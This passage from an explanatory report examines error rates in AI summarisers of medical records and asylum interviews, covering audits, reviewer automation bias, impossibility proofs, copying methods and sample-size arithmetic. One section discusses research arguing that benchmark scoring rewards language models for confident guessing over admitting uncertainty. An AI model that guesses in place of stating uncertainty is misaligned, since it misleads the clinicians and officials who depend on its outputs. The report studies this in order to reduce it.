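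The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters and built an automatic detector that split each summary into individual facts. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared its labels with those of doctors on five more. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations.

The headline figure of 12% is therefore the share of facts that the detector flagged, not the share of summaries. The average summary contained about 60 facts, and the detector flagged about seven of them, so most summaries probably had at least one flag.

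Some of the flags must be false alarms. The detector disagreed with the doctors on about nine of the 295 facts in the five validation summaries. If all nine were false alarms and the same proportion held elsewhere, they would account for about 3 of the 11.79 percentage points. The detector's known mistakes are therefore too few to account for most of the rate, but five summaries are a small sample for judging its accuracy. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", which is too strong, since some may be distortions of what the notes say. The rate doesn't show how many of the flagged facts could have harmed a patient.

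On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so those notes could still cover much more than 5.8% of the relevant information. But an allergy recorded only in a note the tool didn't use would be missing from the summary. The tool may select notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic summariser in San Diego that ran the original GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. It used only certain kinds of notes, and the notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens. Current models accept far longer inputs.

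The Mount Sinai tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one version can't assume that a colleague will see the same one. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

### Draft notes in California

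Taylor, Jost and colleagues studied an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used it for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports the doctors' assessments of 356 of the AI's drafts. The doctors rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

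| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An "accidental inclusion" was something said in the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Such errors would often count as hallucinations under a broader definition. Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error, and some had more than one. If the other drafts had a similar error rate, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error in two months. In one draft, the scribe wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. In another, it wrote an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

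The true rates could be higher, because errors that the doctors missed were not counted. Doctors assessed drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and the researchers did not have the drafts checked against transcripts. The doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

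Safety studies that rely on users' reports share this weakness. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in one hospital unit in which errors were rare, doctors reported less burnout and the actual time saved was modest. The published paper's title, as given by epocrates (2026), describes the safety outcomes as "physician-reported". Few reported errors could mean that the tool is accurate, that doctors overlook its errors, or both.

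### Discharge summaries in Japan

Nakano and Imura did compare the summaries with the source in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026). They are physical therapists at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, where a commercial service called Ubie drafts the summaries from patients' records. They checked every statement in 11 randomly selected drafts, using the error categories of Asgari and colleagues.

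Nine of the 11 drafts had at least one error. They contained 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission. With so small a sample, the true share of drafts with an error could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

Twelve of the hallucinations were mistakes of context, mostly old test results or assistance levels presented as current. This is the same error as listing a drug that the patient stopped taking in 2023. Rehabilitation records contain repeated measurements of the same ability as the patient improves, so many of the values are outdated. Another six were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient did not have, and five of the six were major.

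These errors occurred despite a detailed prompt. The hospital's staff wrote it with instructions to sort the information under nine headings, and revised it repeatedly to suppress recurring hallucinations. Nakano and Imura did not keep the results for earlier versions, so we don't know how much the revisions helped. They suggest splitting the prompt into several simpler steps. That might work, but Asgari and colleagues got many more errors when they had the model extract facts before writing.

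The drafts still cut the median time to complete a summary from 23 minutes to 10, including the therapist's corrections. Therapists timed themselves, and the study compared only 16 summaries from before the change with 22 from after it. Nakano and Imura assessed the drafts before correction, so their study doesn't show how many errors remained in the finished summaries.

Summaries written without AI contain errors too. Healthcare Innovation's *LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a study of 100 hospital stays in which doctors' summaries were as likely as a model's to contain hallucinations, though some of the details counted as doctors' hallucinations may have been true. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies.

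### What institutions disclose about their methods

The table includes these four tools and a model that a children's emergency department tested in 2026. The entries for that model and the Mount Sinai tool are based on Yesil Science's summaries of the studies.

| Tool | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Automatic check before use | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Withheld | Not disclosed | None described | Specialists in the pilot, then decision-makers |
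| Epic, Mount Sinai | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | Clinicians |
| Scribe, UC Davis | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | The doctor who saw the patient |
| Ubie, Kyoto | Published, written by the hospital | Not disclosed | None reported | The responsible therapist |
| Children's emergency department | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | The discharging doctor |

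None of these studies compared a tool with and without fine-tuning or an automatic check, so readers can't tell from their error rates which method works in practice. In Kyoto, even the therapists did not know which model they were using. All five tools depend on a person to find the remaining errors.

### Do busy reviewers catch the errors?

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October, provides the most direct evidence, from a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children being discharged to have their documents prepared either from the usual templates or by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors reviewed and signed each draft, and the researchers compared the drafts with the final versions.

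| Error in the AI drafts | Total | Corrected by doctors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 (18%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 (73%) |

If the errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. An unsupported addition is probably easier to notice because it mentions something the doctor doesn't remember happening. A wrong expansion replaces something that is in the notes. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a doctor who wrote "MS" may read the expansion without checking it.

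Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but still missed 20 of the 44 errors in the table. The hospital could prevent many of the missed errors by telling the model to leave abbreviations as they are, or by having a program expand them from the hospital's own list, though the trial tested neither remedy.

Nobody rated any discrepancy in the final medical records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but the trial had only 58 AI-assisted cases, so such discrepancies could still occur in up to about 5% of cases. The trial was also limited to a single department. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the usual ones. Yesil gives no figures for omissions.

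A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York also suggests that doctors trust AI drafts too readily. This tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes is called automation bias, and polished writing can encourage it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an Epic tool on 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by doctors. But senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

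The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of safety. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some doctors may have had better drafts or cared less about style, and two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no error that concerned the doctor. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, Wang and Wang (2026) point out that a low rate of editing can mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They also warn that review can fail when people are overworked or become less attentive over time.

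Editing can even make a draft less complete. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors prepared discharge notes for 50 cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness before the doctors edited them and 4.23 after. Notes written without AI scored 4.03, so the loss from editing was small compared with the gain from using a draft.

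Few studies have measured what reviewers miss. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found 52 studies of AI scribes published since 2023. Only four were randomised trials, few formally checked accuracy, and hardly any monitored harm.

### Checking in advance or leaving it to the user

The specialists in the Home Office pilot looked for errors before anyone relied on the summary, and could reject it without having to decide the case. A doctor signing a discharge summary checks the draft while trying to finish the paperwork and see the next patient. The specialists should therefore be more thorough, but no study has compared the two kinds of review on the same summaries.

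The number of faulty summaries that go unnoticed could depend heavily on the user. Suppose 1,000 asylum summaries included 90 that specialists would have removed. If decision-makers recognised these as often as doctors recognised unsupported additions, about 16 would go unnoticed. If they did only as well as doctors did with abbreviations, about 65 would. These figures are rough illustrations, because the documents and errors are different. An asylum official has the full transcript, which a doctor reviewing a scribe's note often lacks. But the doctor has just seen the patient and may remember what happened, while the official may not have conducted the interview.

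Checking everything in advance takes a lot of time, because a specialist has to read the source to find what the summary left out. This removes much of the reason for using the tool. Nakano and Imura recommend that reviewers concentrate on the parts most likely to contain major errors, which in their drafts were the diagnosis, other illnesses and physical function. For an asylum summary, an institution might choose dates, places, names and the account of persecution.

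An institution can also check a random sample thoroughly. Wang and Wang recommend combining random audits with audits of the riskiest cases. They also recommend writing down in advance who reviews which output and what happens when they find an error. The auditors need to compare the source, the unedited summary and the final document, because a record of edits shows only the errors that somebody noticed.

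For the asylum tool, they would also have to check whether any mistake in a summary reached the written decision. The Home Office's evaluation recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout, followed by a full evaluation on a larger scale.

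## How low can the error rate go, and how low must it be?

Monitoring gives an institution an error rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The mathematical proofs behind the common view that some errors are unavoidable mostly concern models that have to supply facts from memory or compute a difficult answer, whereas a summariser has the facts in its prompt. Asgari and colleagues cite one such proof when they write that hallucinations and omissions may be "intrinsic theoretical properties" of current models.

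### What the impossibility proofs cover

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the proof. It treats a language model as a program that returns one output for each input, and supposes that a function *f* gives the only correct output. A model hallucinates if its output differs from *f*'s on any input, no matter how many examples of *f* it has trained on. Xu and colleagues list the outputs of all the models in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each input. They construct an *f* that differs from the first model on the first input, from the second model on the second input, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong on at least one input, and a similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

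This argument works only if the correct answer can be anything, including whatever a given model does not output. In summarisation, the source determines which statements are correct. A program that copies the first sentence of every record never writes an unsupported statement, so no proof can rule out a summariser without hallucinations. Such a program would be almost useless, but the theorem doesn't limit how useful a faithful summary can be. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities. The tasks they identify as beyond current models are computationally hard, such as listing every string of a given length, unlike checking "She takes propranolol" against a five-line record.

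Even where the theorem applies, a model that fails on infinitely many inputs can still fail rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can push the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. Both results can hold because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny combined probability. Suppose half of all records are one page long, a quarter are two pages, an eighth are three pages, and so on without limit. A model that failed on every record longer than 20 pages would fail on infinitely many possible records, but on only about one in a million of those it received. The proof doesn't show that today's training methods reach such a rate.

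A statistical argument comes closer to explaining everyday hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume error-free training data and no prompt. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as it should rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. Under these and some technical assumptions,

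hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear only once in the training data − miscalibration − small terms.

If half of the facts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times. *Innovation* (2026), which extends this work, notes that one version of the bound no longer implies any errors when the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one assumes something about their probabilities.

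Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that a model must invent facts when it summarizes a source, because a system could check each output against the source and filter out the mistakes. Current detectors do this badly, but not because of a mathematical limit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the bound to models that receive a prompt:

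error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − δ.

Here *m* is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and invalid responses. The largest number of valid responses to any prompt is *v*, the smallest number of invalid ones is *e*, and δ is the miscalibration. For a stranger's birthday, *m* is high because the training data contains no pattern to learn. For a summary, the prompt contains the information that separates valid from invalid responses. A good enough model could therefore bring *m* close to zero, and the bound would then no longer imply that it must make errors.

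Weaker models still get such tasks wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counts letters reliably. The prompt contained the answer in both cases, so the improvement came from the better model.

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the instructions. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

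*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. Developers could score clinical notes in the same way, so that "dose not stated" earns more than a guess.

### Copied sentences can still mislead

A system that only copies sentences can't fabricate an eye examination, but its summaries can still give a false impression. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 older systems had assembled from pieces of news articles. The checkers found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

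Most of these problems were words such as "he" or "but" that referred to something the summary had left out. Only about 5% of summaries contained a false connection. One joined fragments of an article about Mount Everest so that 200 climbers seemed to have died cleaning up rubbish. In the article, they had died trying to reach the summit. Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, for example through a biased selection of sentences.

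The same thing could happen with the invented telephone consultation. "She took propranolol for migraine" copies the start of line 3 exactly, but a reader who doesn't see the rest won't learn that she stopped in 2023. In a longer record, "He has diabetes" could be copied from a passage about the patient's uncle and appear to describe his father. Copying whole passages reduces this risk. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the system that took the first three sentences caused the fewest problems, though a clinical record rarely puts everything important at the beginning.

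Links to the source also help, because the reader can see the text around a copied sentence. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) describes a system that builds discharge summaries by extraction and links each sentence to its evidence in the clinical notes, so people can audit the result.

### What rewording costs

Developers can choose how far a summary departs from the source's wording. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of rewording by constraining the generated text, and had people judge 10,200 summaries. Factual accuracy generally fell as rewording increased, at a rate that depended on factors such as the training data.

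A study of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller and faster, found a similar trade-off by accident. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed half of the weights from five models, now old, and tested them on news, legal contracts and medical trials. Automatic measures gave the pruned models a lower risk of hallucination in nearly every comparison, though one might expect a damaged model to make more things up.

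People then compared summaries of 100 news articles by two of the models before and after pruning. The table shows how often they judged each version worse.

| Problem | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

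With Llama, pruning reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. If pruning had no effect, differences this large would occur only about 2% of the time for hallucinations and 1% for omissions. With Mistral, both differences could easily be due to chance.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of a model's stored knowledge, forcing it to rely more on the source. As they removed more weights, the summaries shared more wording with the source and the measured risk of hallucination fell. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because pruning changes many things at once and automatic detectors tend to score copied text favourably. Pruning is not a good remedy for a hospital, since it would replace some invented facts with omissions.

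Newer methods encourage copying more directly. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts for answering questions from a supplied text. With Mistral 7B, an ordinary prompt for source-based answers had an average faithfulness score of 78. Telling the model to select and reorder sentences from the text raised the score to 88 but made the answers much less fluent. A softer method, in which the model revised its answer until it copied enough, scored 87 without the loss of fluency. Automatic detectors produced these scores too, so the same caution applies.

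*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) changes the model's choice of words as it writes. Before the model picks each token, the program adds a bonus α to the score of every token that follows the previous token somewhere in the source. For Llama 3.1 8B, Iyer and Caragea used α = 3, which multiplies a token's odds against one without the bonus by e³, or about 20. The invented record contains "She took" but not "She takes", so if each word is one token, the bonus would help the model get the tense right. In human evaluation, the bonus significantly improved faithfulness without making the summaries harder to read.

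Matching pairs of words doesn't guarantee a true sentence. Every word pair in "She has helped some patients" appears in the invented record, but in that record it was regular sleep, not the patient, that helped. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

An institution could choose how much copying to allow in each part of a summary. Doses, allergies, dates and an applicant's account of violence suit exact wording, while a rambling history needs rewriting. To test whether a new method improves faithfulness or only copies more, the institution should compare summaries with the same amount of copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, did this for the methods of the time and found no consistent improvement, but they also trained a selector whose chosen summaries were both more faithful and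 less copied than the baseline's.

### How many clean summaries show a low error rate?

A vendor that reports no errors in a test has not shown that the error rate is zero. If a share *p* of all summaries is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value at which this chance is 5%, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

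To show that fewer than 1% of summaries are bad, an institution needs to check about 300 and find no bad ones. If it finds any, it needs a larger sample.

| Bad summaries found | Sample needed to show a rate below 1% | Sample needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A tool that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of producing 300 summaries without an error. An institution should therefore fix the sample size in advance and make it large enough that a tool can pass with a few errors.

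Most of the clinical experiments are far too small to establish rates this low. The prompt in Asgari and colleagues' experiment 8 left one major hallucination in 25 notes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 20% for the share of affected notes. Experiment 11 had no major omissions in 25 notes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Both calculations assume that the notes were a random sample of new cases, and they were not.

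Comparing two good tools takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 summaries from each tool.

Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators needed 21 minutes per summary. At that rate, one reader would spend 105 hours checking 300 summaries and 1,050 hours checking 3,000. Readers also miss errors. If they overlooked a fifth of the bad summaries, the sample of 300 would have to grow to 375.

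A low average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose the Home Office checked 300 asylum summaries and found no errors, but only ten of the interviews were in a particular language. The error rate for that language could still be as high as 26%. An institution that wants to protect such applicants has to check a larger share of their cases than of other applicants' cases.

### Grading errors by likelihood and harm

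A wrong date for a headache matters less than a missing allergy, so a single limit for all errors makes little sense. Asgari and colleagues adapted a method used by makers of medical devices to grade each hazard by how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Their five grades of likelihood run from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, to "very high", for errors in more than 90%. The five grades of harm run from a minor injury or inconvenience to one patient up to the death of several patients. A chart combines the two grades into an overall risk.

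They applied it to major errors. In their 18 experiments, 44% of hallucinations were major but only 16.7% of omissions were. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of a typical error in their data. But omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions (0.64 per note) and 84 major hallucinations (0.19 per note). About a third of the major omissions concerned past illnesses, medicines, allergies, or family and social history, the category that includes the penicillin rash. A limit on hallucinations alone would leave out most of the major errors in this study.

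The likelihood grades are too coarse for software that writes many notes. Error rates of 0.9% and 0.001% both count as "very low", but in a million notes the first would mean 9,000 errors and the second 10. A test on 25 notes also can't show that an error is rare enough for this grade.

### Are human-written notes the right benchmark?

Doctors make mistakes too, so one could require a summariser to do at least as well as they do. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found that notes written by people had an average of one error and four omissions. Asgari and colleagues describe the error rates of their best prompts as "sub-human".

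They support this by comparing only the major errors in their own notes with all the errors in the human notes. The claim still holds for experiment 11 in a fairer comparison that includes minor errors, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. But different readers checked the two sets of notes and may have used different definitions, which matters because a strict reader finds many more omissions than a lenient one.

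Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians on their own team write notes from transcripts, then checked them in the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. This is better evidence because the errors were counted the same way, and it doesn't support the idea that the model's notes are more complete than people's. The test is still artificial, because a doctor normally writes from memory after seeing the patient, often in a hurry, and may know things that nobody said aloud.

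Even if a model and a doctor made the same number of errors, the risks might differ. A doctor may forget a symptom or mistype a dose, but is unlikely to describe an examination that never took place, as two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited did. Doctors' unsupported statements may also be true, because doctors may have outside knowledge of the patient, which a model lacks. A model's fluent writing can also make its made-up details hard to notice.

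A model can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, while individual doctors make different ones. This makes such a mistake more harmful but also easier to fix, because a single correction can remove it everywhere.

The most useful comparison would be between notes doctors wrote themselves and AI drafts that doctors had corrected, since other people rely on those documents. In the NYU Langone pilot, the summaries that started as AI drafts had more inaccuracies. There is no human benchmark for summaries of asylum interviews. The Home Office reported that its specialists removed 9% of the AI summaries, but it published no error rate for summaries that officials wrote themselves.

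### What regulators and health services require

Official rules require developers and users to control errors, but the main ones for these tools set no maximum rate. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured. The Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, but exempts some that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. The Act does not bind the British Home Office.

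In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, grade each hazard by likelihood and severity, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the hospital or practice that uses the software. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England relies on both standards and expects clinicians to check the output, but it doesn't give an acceptable error rate either.

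The buyer therefore has to choose a number. One way is to start from the harm it is willing to accept. If *m* is the share of summaries with a major error, *u* the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and *h* the share of missed errors that hurt somebody, then

harm per summary = *m* × *u* × *h*.

Suppose a hospital accepts harm from one summary in 10,000 and estimates that one missed major error in ten hurts a patient. In the trial at a children's emergency department, doctors missed 18% of unsupported additions and 73% of errors involving abbreviations. If the hospital's doctors miss 18% of major errors, *m* can be as high as 0.56%, but if they miss 73%, it must be below 0.14%. Showing that a tool meets the first limit would take about 540 summaries without a major error, and the second would take about 2,200.

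A hospital can estimate *m* by checking a random sample, and *u* by planting known errors in drafts of closed cases and counting how many its doctors find. *h* is mostly guesswork, because hardly any studies of these tools have followed patients to see whether an error harmed them.
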